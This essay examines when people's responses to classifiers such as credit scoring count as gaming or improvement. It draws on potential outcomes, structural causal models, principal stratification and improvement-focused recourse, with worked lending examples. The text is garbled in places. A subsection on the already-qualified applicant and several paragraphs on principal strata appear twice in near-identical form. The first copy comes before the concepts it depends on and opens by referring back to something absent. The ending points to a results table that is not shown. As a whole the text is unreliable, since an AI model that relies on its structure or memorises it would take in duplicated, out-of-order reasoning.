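# When the same action is gaming for some people and improvement for others

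## Proxies, true outcomes and effects that differ from person to person

Banks, colleges and employers often make decisions about people with a classifier, a rule that takes a person's recorded features and returns a yes or a no. People who know roughly what the rule rewards act to change those features. Researchers call this improvement if it makes someone a better borrower or student, and gaming if only the recorded features look better. These terms are easy to apply when an action has the same effect on everyone who takes it, but many actions affect people differently, and then it is unclear what the terms describe.

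### One lender, one action

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose credit score clears a cutoff, and an applicant just below it opens a second credit card. Scores commonly reward low utilization, the share of the total limit on a person's cards and similar accounts that is in use. If she owes $1,800 against a limit of $3,000, her utilization is 60%. The new card, with another $3,000 limit, immediately lowers it to 30%, even though she still owes $1,800.

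Papers disagree about whether this is gaming. Podimata's survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), uses almost exactly this case and calls it gaming, because people who add credit cards have not become more creditworthy. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) lists opening credit lines alongside cosmetic résumé edits and cheating on tests. But *Unifying Perspectives* (2024), a paper on explanations that tell rejected applicants what to change, counts new accounts as credit building when they are opened over time and kept in good standing.

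Opening a credit card can be gaming for one person and improvement for another. Suppose four applicants open the same card. The first lives close to her limit and misses payments whenever her wages come late. The spare credit carries her through those weeks, so she repays a loan on which she would otherwise have defaulted. The second never uses the card and repays his loan, as he would have done anyway. The third has lost his job and will default with or without the card. The fourth had been coping, but she runs up a balance on the new card and cannot carry both debts. All four scores rise, and the lender sees the same change in all four files.

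*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes "piggybacking", in which a credit-repair company charges a fee to add a customer as an authorized user on a stranger's old, well-kept account. The customer never receives a card, but the account's good history enters their record. Their repayment behaviour doesn't change. Because piggybacking gives customers nothing to spend or fall back on, it is hard to see how it could help one customer repay and push another into default. A real credit line could do either, because it gives people borrowing power that they use in different ways.

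### Strategic classification in brief

The study of such responses goes by the name of strategic classification. Podimata traces it to a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, who modelled the situation as a Stackelberg game, one in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then reacts. The decision-maker publishes a rule f. A person with features x sees the rule and moves to whatever features x′ give the largest value of

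value of the decision at x′ − cost of moving from x to x′.

The decision-maker then applies f to x′, usually without ever seeing x.

In the early models, this move does not change the person's actual quality, so every response is gaming, and the designer's task is to keep the rule accurate despite it. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) with changing this by letting people put effort into actions that make a real difference, and with showing that a simple linear rule can steer rational people towards those actions.

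The true outcome is what the decision-maker cares about, and the proxy is the measured feature or score that stands in for it when the decision is made. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) uses 301,536 credit scores, and its outcome is whether the person fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. The lender needs a proxy because it has the score on the day of the application but may not learn the outcome for up to two years.

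Improvement is a response to the classifier that makes the true outcome better. Gaming is a response that raises the proxy or the prediction without improving the true outcome. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) formalizes this distinction. Both definitions depend on a causal claim, so we need to know what it means for a new card to *cause* one person's repayment.

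### Two outcomes for each person

The usual answer compares what happens with what would have happened. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, building on work by Donald Rubin, gives every person two potential outcomes, one under the action and one under a stated alternative. For a loan applicant, write Y(1) = 1 if she would repay having opened the credit line and Y(1) = 0 if she would default. Y(0) records in the same way what she would do without the line. The individual effect of the line on her is

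Y(1) − Y(0).

The definition of an effect has to include the alternative. Opening a card may help an applicant compared with doing nothing but hurt her compared with paying down her balance. Holland also stresses that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, because she either opens the card or doesn't.

The notation relies on two further assumptions, which Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) explains. One person's outcome must not depend on who else acts, and the action must have either a single version or versions that all have the same effect. The second assumption would be doubtful if the action covered both a card with a $300 limit and a store card with a very high interest rate, because their effects could differ.

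When each of the two potential outcomes can take two values, there are exactly four kinds of person. The action improves those who repay only if they open the line and harms those who repay only if they don't. The rest repay either way or default either way. Hernán and Robins divide patients into the same four types, which they call helped, hurt, immune and doomed. They illustrate individual effects with a made-up family of 20 Greek gods and heart transplants. The operation saves six of them and kills six, while four live regardless and four die regardless, so ten die whether everybody has the operation or nobody does.

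A structural causal model explains where the types come from. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, that says how the variable arises from its causes and from background factors particular to the person. For the lender two equations will do:

score = g(line, U₁)

repayment = h(line, U₂)

The variable "line" is 1 if the applicant opens the credit line and 0 if not. U₂ stands for everything else that affects repayment but isn't measured in the model, such as how steady her income is, whether a relative would help out, and what she tends to do with spare credit. As Miller and colleagues note, once the background factors have definite values, every other variable in the model does too. So U₂ determines both Y(0) and Y(1), and therefore her response type. The same equation h can hold for all applicants even if opening the line helps some of them and ruins others.

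*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) presents the structural causal model as a general theory of causation, and *Causal Inference: A Tale of Three Frameworks* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) reviews it alongside potential outcomes. The two notations are interchangeable for the lender's problem, but the graphs that usually accompany the equations are much less informative. In Hernán and Robins's convention, an arrow from "line" to "repayment" means that the line has a direct effect on repayment for at least one individual. The arrow doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative, or how many people the line affects, so researchers would draw the same graph whether a card helps nearly everyone or harms nearly everyone.

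### Three levels of effect

"The effect" of an action can refer to many different quantities, as the Oxford lecture notes *Chapter 3 Causal Effects* point out. Three of them matter for gaming.

| Level | What it is | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Individual effect | One person's true outcome with the action, minus the same person's true outcome without it | Y(1) − Y(0) |
| Conditional average effect | The mean individual effect among people who share the same recorded features x | E[Y(1) − Y(0) given X = x] |
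| Population average effect | The mean individual effect over everyone in a stated population | E[Y(1) − Y(0)] |

Holland points out that a well-run experiment can estimate an average effect even though it never reveals any individual's effect. The mean of the individual differences equals the difference of the means, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], so each mean can be estimated from a different group of people.

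The conditional average effect is the one most likely to mislead, because it sounds personal. Suppose two applicants have identical files, and the line improves one and harms the other by the same amount. Their conditional average effect is zero, which is wrong for both. Recording more features narrows the group of people with identical files, but nothing guarantees that the group will ever contain only people who respond the same way. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022), on advice that should make people better off, distinguishes the individual's chance of improvement from the chance within a subgroup of similar people. Estimating the individual chance requires the full structural causal model, so the method uses the subgroup chance when only the causal graph is available.

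### Different costs, different score gains, different effects

The literature on strategic classification has a good deal to say about people who differ, but mostly about differences of another kind.

Much of this research concerns the cost of acting. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) divide applicants into an advantaged and a disadvantaged group and assume that any given rise in features costs the disadvantaged group at least as much as the advantaged one. When the disadvantaged group's costs are strictly higher, the decision-maker's best rule wrongly admits some advantaged applicants and wrongly rejects some disadvantaged ones. Their leading example is test preparation, which they assume raises exam scores without making anyone readier for college. Who takes the course depends on money, but its effect on the true outcome is zero for rich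 and poor alike.

People can also differ in how far an action moves their proxy. In the model of Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, the rise in score is random, and its distribution depends on the action, the person's group and whether the person already qualifies. The effect on the true outcome depends only on the action. Manipulation doesn't change whether anyone is qualified, and improvement makes everyone who chooses it qualified. The model therefore excludes students who study hard but stay unqualified, and students who are set back by the effort.

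Researchers have paid far less attention to effect heterogeneity, which means that the same action changes the true outcome differently for different people. Podimata reports that they have mainly studied two kinds of difference between people. In the first, populations have different distributions of features and outcomes. In the second, some people are less able to adapt because adapting takes them more money or effort, or because they understand the rule less well. Neither kind requires that the same change help one person and hurt another.

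The standard equations often rule out effects that differ from person to person. In *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection*, Vo, Aadil and colleagues (2023) follow earlier work in modelling a student's future college grades as a linear function of the features on the application, plus a personal noise term. The coefficients are the same for every applicant to a given department, so students may start from very different levels, but one more point of high-school average adds the same amount to everyone's expected college grades. They also assume that effort improves features at the same rate for everyone, and acknowledge that this may overlook significant individual variation in how people respond. Other models write the true outcome as a fixed function of the features. Two people with the same features then have the same outcome before and after any given change, and if the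 decision-maker records all those features, the conditional average effect equals the individual effect.

In real life, people can differ in all three ways at once. Differences in cost affect who opens the credit line, differences in the size of the score gain affect who clears the cutoff, and differences in the effect on repayment affect who repays the loan. Only the last makes it hard to say who is gaming, so it helps to hold the other two fixed.

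### A running example

The following numbers are invented. A thousand applicants all open the same kind of credit line at the same cost, and their scores all rise by the same amount. "Repays" means the applicant would repay this lender's loan if she got it, so the outcome doesn't depend on the lender's decision. The two mixes differ only in how many applicants belong to each response type.

| Response type | Repays without the line | Repays with the line | Individual effect | First mix | Second mix |
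|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved by the action | No | Yes | +1 | 300 | 150 |
| Good outcome either way | Yes | Yes | 0 | 400 | 550 |
| Bad outcome either way | No | No | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Harmed by the action | Yes | No | −1 | 150 | 150 |
| **Repayment rate without the line** | | | | 55% | 70% |
| **Repayment rate with the line** | | | | 70% | 70% |
| **Population average effect** | | | | +15 points | 0 |

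In the first mix, 400 + 150 = 550 applicants would repay without the line, and 300 + 400 = 700 repay with it. The population average effect is the improved share minus the harmed share, 30% − 15% = 15 percentage points. No applicant has an individual effect of 15 points, because the line either changes whether a person repays or it doesn't.

The second mix replaces 150 people whom the line would have improved with 150 who repay regardless. The total who repay is then 700 with or without the line. Repayment still depends on the line for 300 people, but the gains and losses cancel. The line harms the same 150 people as before.

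For many applicants, the action raises their score but doesn't change whether they repay. This proxy-only change applies to 550 people in the first mix and 700 in the second.

Whether opening a credit line to raise a score counts as gaming could depend on the action, the individual response or the population. If it depends on the action, opening the line either is gaming or isn't, whoever does it. If it depends on the individual response, opening the same card can be improvement for one applicant and gaming for her neighbour, depending on how it affects each one's repayment. If it depends on the population, the thousand openings are improvement in the first mix, where repayment rises on average, and gaming in the second, where it does not.

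## The view that gaming is a property of the action

One way to decide whether someone has gamed a classifier is to look only at what they did. On this view, paying an impostor to sit an exam is gaming and studying for it is improvement, whoever the student is, so we can sort the available actions once and apply the result to everybody.

The causal-feature rule is the usual way to distinguish improvement from gaming. Under this rule, changing a feature that affects the true outcome is improvement, and changing a mere symptom is gaming. A borrower's debts affect whether she can keep up with a new loan, so reducing them is improvement. A symptom tends to accompany a good outcome without helping to produce it. People with old credit accounts may repay more often than newcomers, but piggybacking on a stranger's account doesn't make a newcomer better able to repay. Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024),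 in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, find this rule in causal models such as that of Miller and colleagues, and criticise it.

### The case for one verdict per action

A lender can publish such a rule, so applicants know before they act what will count. For example, it can announce that it will ignore borrowed account histories and reward paying down debt. Two people who do the same thing are then judged the same way. The lender can also check a bank statement to see whether an applicant paid off a debt, but it has no document that shows whether she would otherwise have defaulted. It does need some general causal knowledge, such as whether money-management courses help borrowers, but one good study could provide that for all its applicants.

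The view also fits how people talk about effort and blame. A student may study for months and raise her test score without becoming any more ready for college. If gaming depended only on her own result, she would have gamed the test. Few teachers would say she did, because she did what they wanted her to do.

Educators already classify test preparation by what people do. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) quotes the testing scholar Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds, from working harder and teaching more to coaching and cheating. Educators can use his list without examining individual pupils.

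### How models build the view in

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a student divides a fixed budget of effort among several activities. The teacher never sees how she divides it and observes only features, such as a test score and a homework score. Feature i is

Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + … ),

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the amounts of effort she puts into each activity, each α says how much a unit of that effort contributes to the feature, and fᵢ is an increasing function that allows for diminishing returns.

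Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test score and her homework score, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework score alone. Cheating or copying raises a single score faster than studying does, but to match an hour of studying on both scores, the student needs 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in all. A teacher who weights the two scores suitably can therefore get her to spend all her time studying. If cheating and copying added 5 points an hour instead, matching an hour of studying would take only 48 minutes, and no grading scheme that rewards higher scores could get her to study at all.

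This result is about incentives. It assumes the evaluator has already decided which kinds of effort to promote, and the model has no variable for what a student learns from an hour of study. The evaluator's preferences need not match the distinction between causes and symptoms. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention the writer Virginia Eubanks's worry that families might avoid food stamps or public housing because a child-welfare risk tool counts the use of public services against them. An evaluator has good reason not to encourage this avoidance, but it is hardly gaming in the ordinary sense.

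The analysis also covers only a single person or a group of people with identical parameters. According to *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022), Alon and colleagues later let each person convert effort into features at their own rate. But an activity that counted as gaming for one person still counted as gaming for everyone.

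Alhanouti and Naghizadeh treat gaming as a property of the action itself. Applicants in their model can manipulate, improve or do nothing. Improving always succeeds. It takes at least as much effort as manipulating but is more likely to raise an applicant's score by a large amount. A firm that anticipates these choices sets a stricter cutoff, which pushes unqualified applicants towards improving. The firm still allows qualified applicants with poor scores to manipulate, because it gains from accepting them.

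The labels "improve" and "manipulate" fit some of these people badly. A qualified applicant who chooses "improve" raises her score without changing her true outcome, because she was already qualified. Choosing "manipulate" also leaves her true outcome unchanged, and the firm may be glad to have accepted her.

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, do without a list of good and bad actions. They start from the odds of a good outcome among people with features x before anyone responds to the classifier:

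η(x) = P(Y = 1 given X = x).

In this model, anyone who moves to new features x′ gets the chance of repaying that goes with those features, η(x′). If 60% of people with one set of features repay and 80% of people with a better set do, an applicant who moves from the first set to the second now has an 80% chance of repaying. The model also assumes that η never falls when a feature rises, so responding to the classifier cannot lower anyone's chance of repaying.

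To work out who changes, Shrivastava and colleagues let everyone who would have repaid before the move go on repaying. A person who would have defaulted becomes a repayer with probability

(η(x′) − η(x)) / (1 − η(x)) = (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

Out of 100 people who make this move, 60 repay either way, 20 repay only because they made it, and 20 default either way. The move improves 20 people and harms nobody, but the odds of repayment would be the same if it improved 30 and harmed 10. In both cases, 60 people would repay without the move and 80 would repay with it.

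Their experiments build in the same assumption. On a FICO dataset about home-equity credit lines, 92 simulated applicants changed their features in response to the new classifier, and 47 of them improved. The simulation drew each applicant's new outcome at random, with probabilities from a curve fitted to the original data, so applicants with the same features who made the same change could have different outcomes only by chance.

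Shrivastava and colleagues say that their assumption suits features that represent skills or substantive credentials better than mere signals. For example, if an applicant cuts her credit utilization from 60% to 30% by opening a second card, the assumption gives her the same odds as people who were at 30% all along, many of whom owe less. The paper leaves to future work both differences between people and causal models that separate improvement from gaming.

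### The assumption of equal effects

A verdict on an action carries over to each person only if the action affects everyone in the same way. The simplest causal equation guarantees this:

Y = θX + U.

Let X be hours of tutoring, Y a student's readiness for college, and U everything else that affects readiness. As in the college-grades model of Vo and colleagues, students start at different levels but all gain the same amount, θ, from each hour of tutoring. If θ is positive, tutoring improves every student, and if θ is zero, it improves none. Tutoring is therefore either improvement for every student or gaming for every student.

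Now let the slope depend on the person:

Y = θ(U)X + U′.

U′ sets the student's starting level, and θ(U) is how much an hour of tutoring changes that student's readiness. Suppose θ(U) is 4 for a student who never understood fractions, 0 for one who already knows the material, and −2 for one who gives up sleep to attend. Because tutoring causes readiness in this equation, the causal-feature rule counts it as improvement for all three, although it helps only the first student.

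The rule could be defended if all the slopes were positive, even if they weren't equal. A weaker condition, which Hernán and Robins call monotonicity, is that no slope is negative. That would rule out the student who loses sleep but not the one who gains nothing.

With a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment, a positive effect on everyone is almost impossible. Every applicant would have to default without the credit line and repay with it, so a single applicant who would have repaid anyway is a counterexample. The defender could appeal instead to each applicant's *chance* of repaying, which might rise a little for everybody, but knowing that credit affects repayment doesn't show that everyone's chance rises.

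Ahmadi and colleagues have one model that assumes gaming is a property of the action and another that doesn't. In their linear model, some features are for gaming and others for improvement, and this division is the same for everyone. Whether someone is truly qualified after responding depends on their new values for the improvement features and their old values for the gaming features. Their other model is a diagram with people on one side and possible criteria for a loan or a diploma on the other. A line joins each person to every criterion they could meet with acceptable effort or expense. The line is blue if meeting the criterion would make that person truly qualified and red if it wouldn't, so the same criterion can have a blue line from one student and a red line from another.

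### What an arrow settles

Researchers often express the causal-feature rule as a graph, with arrows running from causes to effects. But an arrow from X to Y is a weak claim, because an effect on one person is enough to justify it. Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020), in *Causal Diagrams*, note that researchers also draw an arrow when they are unwilling to assume that X has no effect on Y for anyone. X and Y can be statistically independent despite the arrow if gains for some people exactly cancel losses for others, though Suzuki and colleagues expect this to be rare in large samples. Reading the arrow as an average effect requires another assumption, called faithfulness, which excludes such cancellation.

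A missing path in a causal graph is a much stronger claim than an arrow. If no chain of arrows leads from X to Y, whoever drew the graph has assumed that changing X would not change Y for anyone in the population. The absence of a direct arrow isn't enough, because X might still affect Y through a third variable. If there really is no path, calling a change in X gaming is correct for everyone who makes it, whereas an arrow from X to Y doesn't guarantee that the change is improvement for everyone.

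The action view is convincing in cases of fraud because the fraud is gaming no matter who does it. Xie and colleagues describe loan applicants who buy stolen Social Security numbers and students who hire impostors to take the at-home GRE, a graduate admissions test. A stranger's good record doesn't help any applicant repay, and an impostor's answers don't teach the student anything.

### One feature, several ways to change it

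Xie and colleagues object that it is sometimes meaningless to ask whether an observable feature is causal. People mostly can't change a recorded feature directly, so they change something that influences it, which the decision-maker doesn't see. In their graph, two hidden variables influence the one visible feature, but only one of them affects the true outcome. An exam score, for example, can rise because the student learned more or because someone else sat the exam, and the decision-maker can't tell which from the score alone.

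The same problem arises with credit utilization. The applicant who reached 30% by opening a second card could have repaid $900 instead. The lender would have seen the same drop in utilization, but the applicant would have had less debt rather than more credit to draw on.

The objection works against sorting features, but a defender can sort actions instead, as Kleinberg and Raghavan do. Repaying $900 and opening a card are different actions, even if they have the same effect on utilization.

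Xie and colleagues' model is also a problem for this version, because in it the same action can have different results. Unqualified people respond to the classifier by imitating qualified people, either through manipulation or through improvement. Those who manipulate take on a qualified person's features, for example by hiring an impostor, and the decision-maker catches them with probability ε. Those who improve work hard to become like the people they imitate. With probability q they become qualified, and otherwise their features get slightly better but they remain unqualified.

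In one simulation with credit-score data, q is 0.3. About 70 out of 100 people who choose to improve would then get a proxy-only change, the same result that successful manipulators get. This value is a setting in the simulation, so it isn't evidence of how often real effort fails.

Xie and colleagues still use the word improvement for all hundred, but they count successes and failures separately. The decision-maker's objective has one term for the benefit of successful improvement, one for the loss from failed improvement and one for the loss from manipulation. They also describe an "improvement-proof" decision-maker, who cares only about the loss from failed improvement. When at least half the population is unqualified, giving that loss more weight raises the cutoff.

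The label can stay on the action in this way, but it then describes what people attempt, and the lender can't tell from it whether a particular applicant became more likely to repay. The model also still leaves out much of how people differ. Everyone who tries to improve has the same chance q of succeeding, so failure is bad luck and doesn't depend on the person, and trying never makes a qualified person unqualified.

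### Describing the action more finely

A defender of this view can reply that these examples describe the action too broadly. If meeting a criterion makes one student truly qualified but not another, perhaps the two did different things to meet it. Likewise, "opening a credit line" may be too broad to classify as gaming or improvement, while "opening a credit line while having no debt" is narrow enough.

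Some refinements clearly help. For instance, paying off a credit card every month and spending up to its limit are different actions. Both descriptions are about what someone does, and a lender could publish them and check them against an account history.

"By someone without debt" describes the borrower rather than the action, and it still doesn't separate gaming from improvement. Some people without debt would use the card to get through a late payday, and others would use it to run up their first debt. The defender can add "with unsteady wages", and then "who spends cautiously", but each addition only describes the person in more detail. Adding the motive doesn't help either, because all these applicants may have opened the card to raise their scores.

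A simplified medical example from Hernán and Robins shows how detailed the description of an action must be. Suppose a heart transplant kills only patients who are allergic to anaesthesia. Going without one kills only patients whose hearts pump less than 20% of their blood with each beat, and pancreatic cancer kills patients whether or not they have the operation. The transplant harms a patient, meaning that she dies with it but would have lived without it, only if she has the allergy but neither the very weak heart nor the cancer. "A transplant for someone with the allergy" is therefore still too coarse a description, since some of those patients would have died anyway. A description that includes all three facts fixes the patient's response type.

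The same is true of the background factors, U₂, in the lender's equation for repayment. "Opening a line, given this exact value of U₂" has a definite effect on repayment, which is the individual effect. Describing actions this finely saves the action view by making it agree with a verdict on each person.

The view loses its practical advantages if the verdict on an action also depends on who takes it. A lender cannot publish a verdict for every combination of wages, relatives and spending habits, and it cannot check whether an applicant tends to spend spare credit. Two applicants who do the same thing would again get different verdicts, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

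The defender could stop earlier, at facts the lender already records, such as having no debt. The verdict would then be right for many people in the group and wrong for the rest. That may be good enough, since people call penicillin a medicine even though it is dangerous for those allergic to it. But penicillin counts as a medicine because it helps far more patients than it hurts, and it would be a poison if everyone were allergic. This kind of verdict therefore depends on who takes the action as well as on what the action is.

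## The view that gaming is a property of one person's response

One of their requirements, which *Informed decision‐making* calls causal necessity, is that a treatment affects the true outcome only in people whose surrogate it also affects. A budgeting course that made people better borrowers without changing their credit files would violate it. For a good surrogate, the treatment should also have some effect on the true outcome among people whose surrogate does change. But that effect is an average across that group, so a credit score could meet both requirements even if hundreds of people's scores changed without any change in how well they borrow.

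*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects to principal strata because a stratum is an unknown subset of the population, and estimating effects within it relies on assumptions that no real experiment could show to be false. Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, asks whether the framework is a goal or a tool. For defining gaming, it is close to being the goal, since whether someone gamed depends on which row of the table she belongs to. The objection about unknown subsets matters more to a lender that wants to act on the definition.

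### The applicant who was already qualified

The two proxy-only changes in the table have opposite consequences for the lender. Opening the line makes an applicant who would default either way look qualified when she isn't, but it corrects a score that was too low for an applicant who would repay either way.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* gives an invented example of both kinds. A hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid, and the model admits everyone without symptoms. A visitor with symptoms can take cough drops, which hide the symptoms but don't treat the infection. Under the example's equations, about 95% of visitors with symptoms are infected, and the cough drops cause the model to admit them by mistake. The other 5% are not infected, so the model is right to admit them after they take the cough drops.

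Taken literally, the definition of gaming covers the healthy visitor and the already-qualified borrower, because the proxy rose and the true outcome didn't improve. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) use the word this way in *The Algorithm Game*. One of their examples is prospective home buyers who start using credit cards and paying them off because creditors will look at their history. Bambauer and Zarsky call this gaming because it doesn't make the buyers more responsible, though presumably many of them could have kept up a mortgage anyway.

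Another way to define gaming is to judge each person's response separately, because an action that helps people on average may not help a particular person. A lender deciding whether to trust one applicant's higher score after she opens a credit card needs to know how the card affected her, since it will lend to her and not to the average person who opened one. Her response was improvement if her true outcome would have been worse had she not acted. It was gaming if her score rose but her true outcome would have been at least as good without the action.

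In potential-outcomes notation, Y(1) is a person's outcome if they make the response and Y(0) is their outcome if they don't. The response is improvement when Y(1) − Y(0) is positive, and gaming when the proxy rises but Y(1) − Y(0) is zero or negative. Four applicants opened the same card, but this was improvement only for the woman who used the spare credit to get by when her pay came late.

The view is appealing because improvement means *causing* the true outcome to get better, and whether a card caused someone to repay is a question about that person. Nobody has to list good and bad actions, or keep refining the description of an action until it fits everyone who takes it. The verdict also matches what each side has at stake, since the lender gains or loses money on this loan and the applicant wants to know whether the card helped her.

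### A definition that looks individual

Miller and colleagues give a formula for improvement that they describe as working at the level of individuals. Suppose a person with features x responds to a classifier f by moving to new features Δ(x, f). The improvement that f brings about for her is

I(f; x) = E[Y with features set to Δ(x, f), given X = x] − E[Y given X = x].

In both terms, X = x refers to the features she had before responding. The formula therefore compares the true outcome after the response with the true outcome before it, among people who started with features x.

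The E in each term stands for an average over people who have the same features but may have different background factors. I(f; x) is therefore a conditional average effect, rather than the effect on one person. If the thousand applicants in the first mix had identical files, I(f; x) would be 0.15 for every one of them, even though the line improves 300, harms 150 and makes no difference to 550.

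In the same causal model, a person's background factors u determine her outcome both with and without the response, and the difference between the two outcomes is the individual effect. Miller and colleagues write improvement across a population as the average of these differences, but they don't define it for a single u.

The distinction makes no difference in their worked example, where a feature X affects the true outcome Y through the equation Y = X + U, and a symptom Z merely reflects Y. The classifier rewards only Z. If changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone, people raise X as well, so they improve in response to a classifier that uses no causal feature. But one more unit of X adds one unit of Y for everybody, so the average improvement from raising X is the same as each person's improvement.

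### Sorting people by score and outcome together

To apply the counterfactual test, we need to know how the action affects both a person's proxy and her true outcome. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial tracks a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, because the outcome that matters, such as a stroke, could take years to appear.

Comparing treated and untreated patients who end up with the same surrogate value can mix up the effect of the treatment with differences that existed before it. Suppose the lender compares people who score 700 after opening a card with people who score 700 without opening one. The cardholders might have scored 680 without the card, so they were probably different borrowers to begin with.

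Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, instead proposed grouping people by both of their potential values, the one with the treatment and the one without it. They called these groups principal strata. Treatment cannot move anyone from one stratum to another. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on surrogate endpoints, explains that a stratum therefore works like a trait recorded before the trial began, and that comparing treated with untreated people inside it gives a causal effect.

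The most important stratum for the lender contains applicants who would clear the cutoff if they opened the line but not otherwise. Combining this stratum with the four response types classifies people by both proxy and true outcome.

| Response type | Rejecting her without the line | Accepting her with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Improved by the action | Correct | Correct |
| Good outcome either way | Mistake | Correct |
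| Bad outcome either way | Correct | Mistake |
| Harmed by the action | Mistake | Mistake |

The lender's decision changes in the same way for all four applicants, but the change in its accuracy differs. The lender wrongly rejects the harmed applicant when she would have repaid, then wrongly accepts her once she has a second debt that will make her default. Under the counterfactual test, her response is gaming, though that is an odd word for something that hurt her as well as the lender.

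Frangakis and Rubin used strata to judge surrogates rather than people. One of their requirements, which *Informed decision‐making* calls causal necessity, is that a treatment affects the true outcome only in people whose surrogate it also affects. A budgeting course that made people better borrowers without changing their credit files would violate it. For a good surrogate, the treatment should also have some effect on the true outcome among people whose surrogate changes. But that effect is an average within the stratum, so a credit score could meet both requirements even if hundreds of people had a proxy-only change.

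*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects to principal strata because each stratum is an unknown subset of the population, and because estimating effects within it relies on assumptions no real experiment could disprove. Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, asks whether the framework is a goal or a tool. For defining gaming, it is close to a goal, because whether someone gamed depends on which row of the table she belongs to. The objection about unknown subsets matters more to a lender that wants to act on the definition.

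### The applicant who was already qualified

The proxy-only changes in two rows of the table have opposite consequences for the lender. Opening the line makes an applicant who would default either way look qualified when she isn't, but for an applicant who would repay either way, it corrects a score that was too low.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* gives an invented example in which the same action causes a wrong decision for some people and corrects one for others. A hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid, and the model admits everyone without symptoms. A visitor with symptoms can take cough drops, which hide the symptoms but don't treat the infection. Under the example's equations, about 95% of visitors with symptoms are infected, and the cough drops get them wrongly admitted. The other 5% are not infected and should have been admitted anyway, so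 the cough drops correct the model's decision.

Taken literally, the definition of gaming covers the healthy visitor and the already-qualified borrower, because the proxy rose and the true outcome didn't improve. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) use the word this way in *The Algorithm Game*. One of their examples is prospective home buyers who start using credit cards and paying them off because creditors will look at the history. They count this as gaming because they think it doesn't make the buyers more responsible. Presumably, many of these buyers could have kept up a mortgage anyway. Bambauer and Zarsky don't mean the word as a criticism, and they think the motives for gaming range from parasitic to noble. In *The right to game AI-systems*, van den Boom goes further, defending gaming in insurance, health and welfare as a legitimate way to contest decisions.

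This usage causes a practical problem because lenders who hear that applicants are gaming the score will usually try to stop them, for instance by ignoring recently opened accounts. That would bring back the original mistake for the already-qualified borrower. She also got the decision the lender would have made if it had known everything about her, and people don't usually call that gaming a system.

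Calling her response improvement would also be wrong, because she is no better a borrower than before. She may even have paid an annual fee to correct somebody else's error. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* separates recourse, advice on how to change one's situation, from contestability, the ability to challenge a decision as wrong. She had grounds for a challenge but opened the card instead. It seems best to describe her response as a proxy-only change that corrected an error, and to keep "gaming" for people whose new score overstates their creditworthiness.

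### Advice that aims at improvement

The same paper turns the individual view into a method for advising people whom a classifier has rejected. Two older methods look for the easiest way to get accepted. Counterfactual explanations find the smallest change in a person's features that would reverse the decision. Causal recourse is more realistic because it accounts for one feature affecting another, but it also aims only at acceptance. Either method may recommend cough drops to the visitor. Improvement-focused recourse looks for the easiest action that gives the person a high enough chance of a good true outcome.

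If the full structural causal model is available, the method calculates an individualized confidence,

γ_ind = P(Y = 1 after action a, given her features before it).

A computer estimates this by simulation.

1. It infers the person's background factors from her record. Since nobody knows her true outcome before the action, the computer first draws one at random, using the probability that her features suggest. It then draws background factors that fit both this outcome and her record.
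2. It applies the action by setting the relevant features to their new values, and leaves her background factors alone.
3. It runs the equations forward to predict her outcome.

The share of runs that end in a good outcome is her individualized confidence.

In the Covid example, each visitor has a background factor U, which is 0 for 91% of people and 1 for the other 9%. If U is 0, she is free of Covid when vaccinated and infected when not. If U is 1, the reverse is true. Symptoms match infection 95% of the time. An unvaccinated visitor with symptoms is almost certainly infected, so her U is almost certainly 0, and she would be free of Covid if vaccinated. Her individualized confidence for vaccination is about 99.5%.

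When only the causal graph is available, the method uses a subpopulation confidence, which is the chance of a good outcome after the action among people who match the person on every feature the action cannot affect. The example includes no feature that vaccination cannot affect, so the subpopulation is everyone, and the confidence is 91%. If the hospital recorded zip codes, it could calculate the confidence for people in the visitor's zip code.

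The visitor's symptoms would be more informative to the hospital than her zip code, but the subpopulation method can't use them because vaccination affects symptoms. Researchers can work out from the graph alone what a population would look like *after* vaccination. If they then selected the people with symptoms, they would get those who had symptoms despite the vaccine. The visitor has symptoms without the vaccine, so she might not be one of them. Vaccination doesn't change her zip code, so using it doesn't cause this problem. A lender advising someone to open a credit line would similarly have to leave out that person's current credit utilization.

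The evidence for the method comes from simulations, because only a simulation can show what would have happened to the same person otherwise. The simulations used four data sets, with ten runs of 200 people on each, and the method had the correct causal model every time. The table gives the share of people with a good true outcome after following the advice. The target was a 95% chance of acceptance for causal recourse and a 95% chance of a good outcome for improvement-focused recourse.

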